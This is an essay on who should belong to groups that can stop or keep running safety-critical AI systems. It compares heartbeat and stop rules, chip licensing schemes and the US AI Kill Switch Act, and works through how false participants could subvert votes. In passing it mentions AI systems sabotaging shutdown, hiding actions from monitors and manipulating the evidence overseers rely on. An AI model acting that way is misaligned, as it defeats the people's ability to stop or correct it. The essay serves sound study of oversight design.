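# Open or Vetted Membership in Groups That Oversee Safety-Critical AI Systems

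## Heartbeats, votes and the question of who may join

An oversight group is a set of people or bodies whose signals or votes decide whether an AI system may run. Its members might be engineers at the company that built the system, officials of several governments, or strangers who signed up on a website. Such groups are proposed out of worry that some AI systems can act faster than a company's board or a court, so somebody must be able to stop them beforehand or at once. These proposals are usually called "kill switches". Most of the argument about them concerns engineering, and a smaller part concerns who holds the switch and how they came to hold it.

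*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. It defines control as operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. Oversight covers governance and review after the fact, which find and correct failures. The paper adds that oversight can prevent harm only where some means of control is available to it. A committee that reads incident reports and publishes its concerns exercises only oversight. The groups discussed here also have a means of control, because they decide whether the machine runs or stops.

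### One data centre, two rules

Suppose a data centre runs a single powerful model, and nine people each hold a secret cryptographic key. Once an hour, each of them may send the data centre a short message, signed with their key, to say they are content for the model to keep running. A signal due from members at fixed intervals is called a heartbeat. Equipment in the data centre counts the valid heartbeats and halts the chips if fewer than six arrive within the hour. The number of members whose signals are needed to decide the outcome, or the share of members in other designs, is called the threshold, which here is six. This arrangement is a keep-running rule, because the system runs only while enough heartbeats arrive.

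The same nine people could instead work under a stop rule, where the system runs by default and halts once six of them vote to stop it.

The two rules differ most when members do nothing. Suppose four of the nine fall ill, lose their keys or lose interest. Under the keep-running rule, only five heartbeats arrive and the data centre stops, possibly without anyone wanting it to. Under the stop rule, the data centre keeps running even if all five remaining members are alarmed, because stopping it takes six votes.

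The group's admission policy determines who the nine members are. It sets out who may join, who decides, and how members lose their places. In an open pool, anyone who generates and registers a key can send heartbeats without a gatekeeper's approval. Such a group has no fixed size, so "six of nine" has to become either a share of all registered keys or a flat number that gets easier to reach as the pool grows. Under vetted membership, a gatekeeper checks and approves each candidate before they may act. Mixed admission lets anyone into the pool and then uses election, random selection or screening to fill the nine seats that hold power.

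Disagreements about admission tend to concern three things. The first is false participants, which computer scientists call Sybils, as when one person registers a thousand keys and poses as a thousand members. The second is capture, in which a company, a government or a faction with its own aims gains control of the group's decisions. The third is legitimacy, which is acceptance by people outside the group that it had the right to decide, even when they dislike what it decided.

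### Signals to the chip

The nearest thing to a heartbeat in the public debate of 2026 is a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to build a keep-alive signal into each data-centre chip. Hall reports it in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an explainer that Scientific American published in September. "Every minute, some message must come in," Nitzberg says, and if it does not come "from the authorities", the system does not operate. This is a keep-running rule with a very short interval. In these remarks he does not say who the authorities are or how many there would be, so the message could come from one ministry or a committee of fifty.

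A minute is also too short for anyone to think. A member who had to signal 1,440 times a day would have a computer send the signals and step in only to switch it off, so each heartbeat would record standing consent rather than a fresh judgement. Manheim and Homewood describe a related failure, in which a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision makes an automated process appear to have human oversight. Longer intervals leave time to deliberate, but they also let a system that nobody wants any more keep running until the last approval lapses.

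Chip hardware researchers have described versions with longer intervals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which outsiders can audit, placed between the chip and the rest of the world. The paper calls the result a flexHEG. The second processor can verify claims about how the owner uses the chip. It can also optionally enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a certain size. It might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrives. Petrie and colleagues largely leave open who sets the rules, with candidates ranging "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states".

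They also describe an operating licence, which is in effect a slow heartbeat. The chip would need a cryptographic licence from some authority, either for risky work such as very large training runs or for any use at all. The licence expires, so the authority can stop the chip simply by not renewing it. Petrie and colleagues regard expiry as the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and could block a "stop" message. That is a good argument for keep-running rules wherever the owner might resist, and it holds equally well whoever renews the licence.

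Petrie and colleagues list ways of combining signatures. A single government might issue licences, or a group of governments might do so, with signatures required from any one member, a majority or all of them. Suppose five governments take part. If one signature is enough, the chip stops only when all five refuse. If a majority must sign, three refusals stop it, and if all five must sign, one refusal does. A seat in the group can therefore be nearly worthless or amount to a veto, so it is hard to judge an admission policy without knowing the voting rule.

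Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a power to switch off particular chips invites abuse. A licensing authority can single out one company, whereas a common ruleset generally binds everyone alike. Their main protection for rulesets is to require the approval of several major states, so that no one government can easily use the scheme for its own political ends. For licences, they suggest a baseline, which they compare to a "bill of rights", that applies when a chip's licence lapses. Small clusters of chips, or workloads that authorities have already signed as safe, would keep running, so a missed heartbeat need not shut down a whole data centre. However, nobody could reliably force users to update the baseline, so a loophole in it would stay open.

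The companion technical paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), comes closer to an admission policy. It specifies that a device should accept an update to its guarantees only if enough "pre-specified stakeholders" have authorised it. A list of such stakeholders is a form of vetted membership, and whoever draws it up does the vetting. The paper also notes that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. If those rules include the list, a group could use its ordinary vote to admit new members, expel old ones or lower its own threshold, and whoever chose the founding members might not control the group for long.

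None of this hardware is close to universal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins active work. A simpler version might need only new firmware that makes existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. It could arrive sooner but would protect less well against physical attack.

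*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same device under the name "offline licensing", in which the chip performs operations only if it holds a licence. Its executive summary says that governments and AI developers may choose to set up such regimes if the risks warrant it, but leaves open which of them should issue the licences. The choice matters a great deal because it determines whether a company is subject to an outside check by a government or has agreed to stop itself by licensing its own chips.

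### A stop order from one official

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical means of shutting down their AI systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

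The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order to use those means, but must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, and a broader class of loss-of-control scenarios. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the order, so the bill's stop rule has a threshold of one.

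Anadolu Agency explained in July that the company would carry out the order itself, rather than the government pressing a single button. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by limiting access or cutting computing power. The checks on the Secretary come after the order is issued. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stands in the meantime. If the Secretary has not ruled within five days, the request counts as refused under the bill. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the Secretary must report to Congress on each order. A company that defies an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

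This design has no group to join, only a cabinet official whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Having a single decision-maker helps in an emergency, because everyone knows whose decision it is and nobody has to assemble a quorum. But one person's misjudgement, or one president's wishes, could stop a system or leave it running.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, before this Congress ends in early January. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that breach, because the breach began inside an internal test and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing.

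### Other hands on the switch

Rival bills give the decision to other people. Under the Frontier Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the kill switch with the companies. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill, but Rand Paul blocked the attempt by objecting on 16 September (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has asked an expert panel to consider a kill switch (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build*, 2026).

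Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that even where a switch would be trivial to build, the incentives do not favour using it, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. Kennedy's version has this problem, which seems to me the weak point of any scheme in which the developer alone decides whether to shut a system down.

 The cost falls on the same people who would have to give the order.

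The US government has already caused frontier models to be shut down without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the models became unavailable to everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's analysis in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security. He argues that the US government can already control frontier AI very tightly on national-security grounds, but that no consistent set of laws tells it when to step in or what test to apply. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* gives the view from Britain, which lost access without warning. British users had no say in the decision, and none of the American bills described above would give them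 one.

By the autumn it was still unsettled who should decide to shut down an AI system. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also in Lawfare, call it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. In November Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew attention to the people who would carry out a shutdown. At every level where one is possible, from the chip to the network, an "intervention owner" has the technical control to carry it out, and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident started, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them.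 The primer's only comment on who should give the order is that some proposals would authorise government officials to do so.

A heartbeat scheme would shorten that chain, because the chip halts when the signal stops and no engineer or data-centre manager has to carry out the group's decision. This saves time, but it also removes the last person who might have questioned a bad decision, so more depends on who belongs to the group.

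The proposals offer little help on who may join. They name officials, states, regulators, manufacturers or the companies themselves as authorities, and contain little or nothing about a pool open to any member of the public. There is also no documented case of such a pool controlling an AI system. The evidence on admission therefore has to come largely from internet governance, blockchains, public consultations, and groups that jointly hold cryptographic keys. These cases are only partly comparable. Many public consultations, for example, let anyone take part but leave the decision to officials, so an actor who floods one with fake comments mainly distorts the record. The same actor in an open pool of heartbeat senders could keep a dangerous system running.

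## How the voting rule decides what a false participant can do

An attacker may want to keep running a system that honest members would stop, or to stop one they would leave running. The number of false participants needed depends on how the voting rule counts signals as well as on who may join, so a hundred can control the outcome under one rule and have no effect under another.

### Heartbeats

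If a vetted group of twelve uses a keep-running rule that needs nine heartbeats, an attacker must control nine members to keep the system on against everyone else's wishes. The attacker could bribe members, steal their keys or get allies through the vetting. Stopping the system takes only four members, because if they stay silent, at most eight heartbeats arrive and the chips halt. Keeping the system on is easier when honest members disagree. If five of them are content for it to run, the attacker needs only four corrupt members to reach nine.

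If anyone can join and the requirement stays at a flat nine heartbeats, one person can register nine keys, have a computer sign with all of them every hour, and keep the system running forever. It would keep running even if ten thousand honest members stopped sending heartbeats in protest. The same person could not stop the system, though, because false participants cannot remove honest members' heartbeats.

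Setting the threshold as a share of the pool makes approval harder to fake, but it also lets false participants block approval by staying silent. Suppose the system needs heartbeats from 75% of registered members to keep running, and 10,000 of those members are honest. If all 10,000 withdraw their approval but stay on the register, an attacker needs 30,000 false participants to keep the system on, since 30,000 is 75% of 40,000. If all 10,000 support the system, an attacker can stop it by registering 3,334 false participants who send no heartbeats, since 10,000 is just under 75% of 13,334.

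Raising the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to keep the system on and easier to stop it. At 90%, keeping the system on takes 90,000 false participants, but stopping it takes only 1,112. At 50%, the figures are 10,000 and 10,001. In general, with H honest members and a threshold of q, the attacker needs qH/(1 − q) false participants to keep the system on and slightly more than (1 − q)H/q to stop it. The product of these two expressions is H² at any threshold, so a designer who wants both attacks to be hard has to recruit more honest members or make false ones harder to create.

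These figures also depend on how the register treats people who leave or go missing. If members can protest only by cancelling their registration, each protest shrinks the pool, and if every honest member cancels, a single false participant makes up 100% of it. Ordinary absence also helps an attacker. With 1,500 of the 10,000 honest members away, 1,334 silent false participants are enough to stop the system.

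### Votes to stop

Under a stop rule that lets any 100 votes halt the system, 100 false participants can halt it whenever they like. But no number of false participants can prevent a halt, because 100 honest votes are still enough to trigger one.

If the rule instead requires votes from 25% of registered members, false participants can both force a stop and block one. With 10,000 honest members, 3,334 false participants can force a stop by voting for it. Blocking a stop that every honest member has voted for takes 30,001 false participants, who only have to stay silent, because their registrations reduce the honest votes to just under 25% of the membership. Honest members will rarely all be awake and in agreement, however. If only 4,000 of them vote to stop, 6,001 silent false participants are enough to block it.

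The table compares these cases. Each open pool has 10,000 honest members, all of whom oppose what the attacker wants.

| Rule | Attackers needed to keep the system on | Attackers needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-running, 9 of 12 vetted members | 9 | 4, silent |
| Keep-running, any 9 heartbeats from an open pool | 9 | No number is enough |
| Keep-running, 75% of an open pool | 30,000 | 3,334, silent |
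| Stop, any 100 votes from an open pool | No number is enough | 100 |
| Stop, 25% of an open pool | 30,001, silent | 3,334 |

A keep-running rule with a flat count is nearly useless in an open pool, because it fails in the case it was designed for. A stop rule with a flat count is more defensible. It allows nuisance stops, but these may be tolerable where missing a danger would be far worse than losing a day's work.

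All of this assumes that someone checks who is voting. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how regulators halt dangerous machinery, describes a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Because the agent required approval from just one person, a single false identity was enough.

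### How much any rule can tolerate

There is a proven limit to the combination of false participants and absent honest members that a vote can withstand. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, studied votes on whether to change the status quo. They wanted a rule with two properties, safety and liveness. Safety, in their strictest sense, means that false voters can never bring about a change that most honest people oppose. Liveness means that the honest people who do vote can still bring about a change if they all want it. They recommend adding imaginary votes for the status quo, which in a yes-or-no vote amounts to requiring a supermajority.

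To see how the limit arises, suppose a register of 100 names contains 10 false participants, 20 honest people who do not vote and 70 honest people who do. The 20 who do not vote might all oppose the change, so at least 46 honest votes in favour are needed to be sure that most of the 90 honest people want it. All 10 false participants may also have voted in favour, and nobody can tell which votes are theirs, so the rule must require 56 votes. The 70 active honest members can supply that many, so safety and liveness are both possible.

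With 20 false names and 30 absent people, the rule would have to require 61 votes, but only 50 honest members are present to vote. In general, three times the false share plus twice the absent share must be less than 100%, and Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better. The example they use to illustrate this condition, with 20% false and 20% absent, comes to exactly 100%, so it just fails. If all honest members vote, the limit is just under one-third false participants, which agrees with the earlier result by Shahaf and colleagues that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) summarises.

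The limit loosens if the people who vote are a random sample of the honest members, because the absent ones then hold much the same mix of views. The absent share plus three times the false share must then stay below 100%. This still allows few false participants when turnout is low. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of some 64,000 eligible people took part. If silent honest people made up 92.5% of a register, false participants would have to stay below 2.5% of it. Automatic heartbeats should keep participation well above 7.5%.

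By the theorem, a supermajority requirement protects the status quo from false participants. Under a stop rule, it protects a running machine from those who want it off, while under a keep-running rule it protects the public from those who want it on. Where wrongly continuing is worse than wrongly stopping and false participants are likely, this seems to me a strong argument for a keep-running rule with a high threshold.

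Blockchains have a remedy for members who stop voting, but it transfers badly to groups that oversee AI systems. Ethereum, a blockchain whose voting members put down deposits, treats a block of transactions as final only when members holding two-thirds of the deposited money agree. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) proposed an "inactivity leak" for when too many members go offline, which slowly reduces the deposits of members who do not vote until those still voting hold two-thirds of the total. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024) describes the working version, in which the leak begins after four consecutive voting rounds without a final block. A member's inactivity score then rises by four for each missed round and falls by one for each round attended.

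A similar leak would defeat an attacker who registers thousands of silent names to stop an AI system, but it would also defeat honest protest. Under a keep-running rule, members say no by staying silent, which a blockchain would treat as a fault. Suppose 10,000 honest members fall silent, 100 false participants keep signalling, and each silent member loses 1% of their remaining weight every hour. After 568 hours (just under 24 days), the false participants hold 75% of the total weight and can switch the system back on. A pool could avoid this by asking absent members to confirm that they still exist, separately from asking whether they approve.

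### Honest mistakes

Well-meaning members can also produce the wrong result. Safety engineers distinguish a dangerous failure, in which a safety function does not respond to a real hazard, from a "spurious trip", in which it acts when there is no hazard (*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, 2020). For an oversight group, a spurious trip is a false stop.

Suppose any one member can stop the system, and each does so wrongly on 0.1% of days, or about once in three years. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false stop on a given day is 1 − 0.999^N for N members. With twelve members, there would be a false stop on about 1.2% of days, which is four or five times a year. With ten thousand, there would be one almost every day, and a day without one about once in sixty years.

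Raising the threshold makes false stops much rarer. If a stop takes two votes on the same day, the twelve members cause a false stop about every 42 years. The pool of 10,000 makes around ten mistakes a day, so it needs a threshold of about 25 to keep false stops as rare. But 25 false participants could then stop the system at will. In a large open pool, a threshold high enough to prevent most accidental stops may offer almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

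Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the general problem its name. When each of several people can take some action alone, it happens more often than it should, even if all of them have good intentions. Their model makes four assumptions:

- Each person wants to act only if the action serves the common good.
- The value of the action does not depend on who takes it.
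- Each person's estimate of that value is the truth plus a random error, independent of everyone else's.
- Any one of them can act whatever the others think.

Suppose the true value of the action is −1, so nobody should take it, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly take the action 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 87% with twelve. The most favourable estimate determines whether the action is taken, even if the average estimate is quite good.

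An oversight group is biased towards whatever one member can bring about alone. If one vote stops the system, the group will stop it too often. The same is true if the system needs a heartbeat from every member, because any of them can stop it by staying silent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this power to block as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. But if a single heartbeat keeps the system on, the least cautious member decides, and the group will run it too long. A chip licence that any one of five governments can renew has this bias, which is the more worrying one if the system is dangerous.

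Majority voting removes most of the problem. In a group of five with the errors just described, at least one member wrongly favours the action 58% of the time, but a majority does so only about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. They start with those able to take the action, but see arguments for including everyone it affects or everyone competent to judge it, and for excluding a party that intends to ignore the result.

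People can also correct for the curse on their own. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if the action's apparent value exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not afflict every group, since agents who know they are fallible will hold back. The correction usually requires some idea of how many others could act. In an open pool, false participants make the group look larger than it is, so careful honest members might become too reluctant to stop anything.

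Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether history supports their proposed remedy, a general norm against acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with his access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the norm on the basis of that concession. The objection has some force for oversight groups, where a lone dissenter may be the only one who has noticed the danger, but it is weaker when the dissenter can make the case to colleagues first and there is time for a vote.

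A power to stop a system can also go unused even when everyone holds it. Perez treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest stop mechanism, because anyone present may press it and no expertise is needed. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. One case cannot show how often bystanders fail to act.

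Too little stopping also appears to be the usual problem in AI incidents so far. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reports of harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. He drew the reports from a database of harms, which is likely to miss needless halts. Needless halts can also do damage. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent.

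### A fictional design with two groups

*Killswitch* (2023), a short LessWrong piece, imagines a system that combines an open vote with a small vetted group. Its author calls it speculative fiction, perhaps on its way to becoming a design document. The scheme is specific enough to test with arithmetic, though the piece is not evidence that it would work.

In the story, an AI project halts if too few or too many members of the public approve of it, if approval changes too fast, or if an unusual number of people check in. Crudely flooding the system with false approvals would therefore stop the project instead of keeping it running. A patient attacker might still keep it running by replacing each lost honest approval with a false one, so that the totals stay within their normal range. False participants who want the project to stop could easily halt it.

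The vetted group provides a check that false members of the public cannot outvote. Its members are independent and use pseudonyms, and the group's size is a low power of two, such as 16 or 32. Each member can halt the project at once by using a "live vote". The whole group's pseudonyms then become public, but nobody else can learn which member voted. This secrecy protects an honest objector from retaliation, but it also makes a member who halts projects maliciously hard to identify and remove.

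A failure to check in on time also counts as a vote, called a "dead vote". The check-in interval ranges from five minutes for the riskiest projects to four hours, and either three or five failures usually halt the project. Suppose members must check in every 15 minutes, each misses 1% of check-ins independently, and three misses in the same interval cause a halt. A group of 16 would then halt the project by mistake on about 5% of days. Doubling the group to 32 raises that to about 32%, because there are many more combinations of three people who could be absent at once. If misses from different intervals were added together, the group of 16 would accumulate about 15 a day and the project would halt within hours.

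If a stop required five simultaneous misses instead of three, the group of 16 would have a false stop about once in 70 years, and the group of 32 about once in 21 months. Shorter check-in intervals would make false stops more common. With check-ins every five minutes and a limit of three misses, the group of 16 would halt the project by accident on about 14% of days, even if nobody became more forgetful.

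A large pool whose threshold is a percentage of its members copes much better with scattered absences. If 10,000 honest members each miss 1% of heartbeats independently, about 100 are missing at any time, give or take a few dozen, and a 75% threshold tolerates 2,500. The open pool is therefore more reliable when forgetfulness is the only problem.

However, outages are often not independent, because members may share a phone network, a time zone or signing software. In machinery, engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one event disables several components together. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models it as the probability that a failure in one channel occurs in all the working channels at once. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, describes a scoring method that sets this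 probability at 0.3 for a system with the worst score in every category.

People may not fail at the same rate as control equipment, but shared failures could still cause false stops. If just 1% of missed check-ins came from an event that silenced the whole group, the project would have a false stop on about 1% of days. At 30%, it would have one on about 25% of days. Raising the limit from three misses to five, or even to all 16, would not prevent these stops, because every member would miss the check-in at once. Having members on different networks and in different countries would help more. A grace period before a halt might too, though it would let a dangerous system run a little longer.

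Shared errors of judgement can also keep a system running. If all twelve members rely on the same monitoring screen and it wrongly shows that all is well, their vote is scarcely better than one person's opinion. Perez warns that an AI system may itself manipulate the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

### One member or all of them

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes two extremes for a committee that oversees a powerful AI system. It suggests that shutting down some systems might require the full consensus of the stakeholders, while for others each stakeholder might have the authority to order a shutdown alone. It does not say which systems belong in which category.

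One corrupt or mistaken member can keep a dangerous system running if shutdown requires consensus, or shut down a useful one if any member can act alone. Critch and Krueger worry that stakeholders who can each shut down a system might do it so often that the system becomes useless, especially if they disagree about whether it is working properly. They compare this arrangement to a hiring committee, where one strong objection is typically enough to reject a candidate. They add that this makes sense to the extent that the committee represents the needs of the whole company, so the case for a veto depends on how the members were chosen.

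Critch and Krueger also consider deliberate abuse. Where society depends heavily on an AI system, anyone who can threaten to shut it down has power. They would grant access to the shutdown mechanism only to "highly secure and trustworthy institutions", and would make that access revocable if anyone suspected abuse or a security breach. They also see this risk as a general argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

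Their conditions amount to vetted membership with a power to remove members. It is hard to see an alternative when stopping the system requires either consensus or only one member's vote. In an open pool, one false participant can keep the system on indefinitely under the first rule by refusing to agree, or keep it off under the second.

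## The case for an open pool

Critch and Krueger would let only trustworthy institutions shut down an important AI system, but somebody has to decide which institutions qualify. Advocates of open pools see that decision as the weak point of vetting. Whoever approves the members can pack the group with allies before a contested vote or expel the people most likely to object, and nobody has that power in a pool that anyone may join.

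### A group without a gatekeeper

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data, has no members. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) lists "open process" first among its principles, meaning that any interested person can take part, know what is being decided and be heard. People take part as individuals, not as delegates of companies or governments, and the IETF commits to listening to technically competent input from any source. By the IETF's count, more than 7,000 people a year write a document, join a mailing-list discussion or attend a meeting.

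However, this principle promises people a say in the discussion but no vote. IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus" without counting votes, and a draft then needs the approval of technical leaders, whom a nominating committee selects. A thousand false participants could clog a mailing list, but they could not outvote anyone. The standards are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes one can ignore it. An oversight group does count signals, and the count determines whether a machine stops. Alvestrand also concedes that several thousand people can rarely reach an informed consensus on a complex subject in a short time, which is one reason some people must act without consulting everyone. The IETF is therefore good evidence for letting anyone join the argument about an AI system, but much weaker evidence for letting anyone send an hourly heartbeat.

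Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, goes further in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020). He argues that every real person should be able to take part in governing the online world, with one vote each, whatever their nationality, wealth, education or expertise, and should lose that right only through death or permanent incapacity. He thinks identity documents are the wrong foundation because people can lose, steal or sell them. Participants should instead prove only that each is one human being, which is the idea behind personhood credentials. On this view, any purge is illegitimate because no official has the authority to remove a living person from the register.

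Ford also objects that governments represent the wrong constituency, because their jurisdiction ends at a border and online communities have no borders. He is writing about online forums, but the point applies fairly well to AI systems. British users, for example, had no say in the American order that cut off their access to two models in June 2026. People abroad would also have no say in an American official's decision not to stop a system that then harmed them. If bearing a risk gives someone standing to act on it, a membership list drawn up by one government leaves out most of the people with standing.

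Opening membership to everyone does not mean they will all join, though. Ford himself describes the volunteers who run Wikipedia and Reddit as unrepresentative, and says that "first-comers and loudmouths" often dominate. The IETF works only in English. An open pool for an AI system would probably consist of people with spare time, a good internet connection and strong opinions about AI, and they may bear no more of the risk than anyone else.

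Another argument for an open pool is that vetting may be unfair to the people it turns away. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) summarises the philosopher David Estlund's view that some people judge better than others, but nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Those left out could therefore rightly object to being ruled by the rest. This argument is persuasive for questions such as how much risk a society should accept, but less so for a narrow technical task such as reading a monitoring log, where a test of competence is easier to defend.

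### Too many people to bribe

Bitcoin and Ethereum are permissionless blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone may help run without approval. Buterin (2020) observes in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* that people sometimes resent it when a project's developers give coins to hand-picked recipients. The same people often do not mind when miners receive billions of dollars' worth of Bitcoin and Ethereum coins for doing computing work under a fixed rule. By analogy, people who lose a vote in an oversight group might accept an admission rule that applies to everyone more readily than a hand-picked list of members, even if the rule produces an odd mix of members.

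FEE's *what does decentralization really mean*, a reprint of an essay by Ethereum co-founder Buterin, gives three reasons for spreading control widely. The system is less likely to fail by accident, it costs more to attack because it has no sensitive central point, and its participants find it harder to collude. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, makes a similar argument. It defines decentralisation as the spread of power over a large, representative base of independent human actors, and warns that a small set of power-holders is vulnerable to collusion.

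An open pool is harder to bribe. In the vetted group of twelve, nine corrupt members were enough to keep the system on against everyone else's wishes, and four were enough to stop it. In a pool of 10,000 with a 75% threshold, a briber would need 7,500 members to keep it on and 2,501 to stop it. If someone made thousands of secret offers, at least one recipient would almost certainly go to the press. An open pool is also harder to threaten, since a government can pressure twelve known officials much more easily than thousands of strangers in dozens of countries.

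All of this assumes that the 10,000 are different people. An attacker who can invent identities does not need to bribe anyone. The argument therefore depends mostly on the words "independent human actors" in a16z's definition, and blockchains do not ensure that participants meet that description. They make influence expensive by tying it to computing power or deposited money, so a rich participant can hold a great deal of it, and an attacker can buy votes attached to tokens. Ford rejects both methods for this reason. An oversight pool would need to be as open as a blockchain without requiring members to commit computing power or money, and no blockchain offers evidence that this combination is safe.

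### When a majority is right

A larger group is also more likely to notice trouble. If each member independently has a 1% chance of spotting a hidden fault in a given week, the chance that at least one member spots it that week is 11% in a group of twelve and 99% in a group of 500. But whoever spots it still has to convince the others, so it also matters how often the group as a whole judges correctly.

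The best-known argument that large groups judge well is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. In the theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one-half. As an odd-sized group grows, its majority then becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1. For n voters, that probability is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

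If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The group of 101 would therefore outperform a specialist who is right 90% of the time, but the group of 11 would not. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is less likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. At 45% accuracy, a group of 11 is right about 37% of the time and a group of 101 only about 16%.

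The theorem also concerns simple majorities, which few oversight groups would use. Suppose a system keeps running only if at least 75% of a large pool approves. If members are right 60% of the time, about 60% of them will approve a safe system, so it will stop. Adding members makes that outcome more certain. A bigger pool would help only if members recognised a safe system more than 75% of the time.

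Independence is the harder condition to meet. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their errors still coincide if they have read the same evidence or learned the same way of interpreting it. If members all rely on one monitoring feed that is misleading one day in ten, each might be right 62.5% of the time on good days and 37.5% on bad days, which still averages 60%. A majority vote of 101 members would then be right about 90% of the time, not 98%. Adding members cannot raise the figure above 90%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the bad days.

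Opinion leaders can do more damage. In one model that the encyclopedia describes, each voter copies a leader's judgement with some probability. If everyone is right 60% of the time when judging alone, but one judgement in five is a copy, then each follower is right only 48% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority of a very large crowd will therefore nearly always side with the leader and be right 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. An open pool of people who follow the same few AI commentators could easily copy more than one judgement in five. This is a reason to give members separate sources of evidence, whether the pool is open or vetted.

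### Filtering ratings instead of people

Community Notes, on the social network X, shows what an open pool can do when software discounts agreement among like-minded people. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and they rate one another's notes. To join, a user needs a six-month history on X and a verified phone number, according to Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. Neither requirement concerns expertise or opinions. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, count 1,408,000 people who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026.

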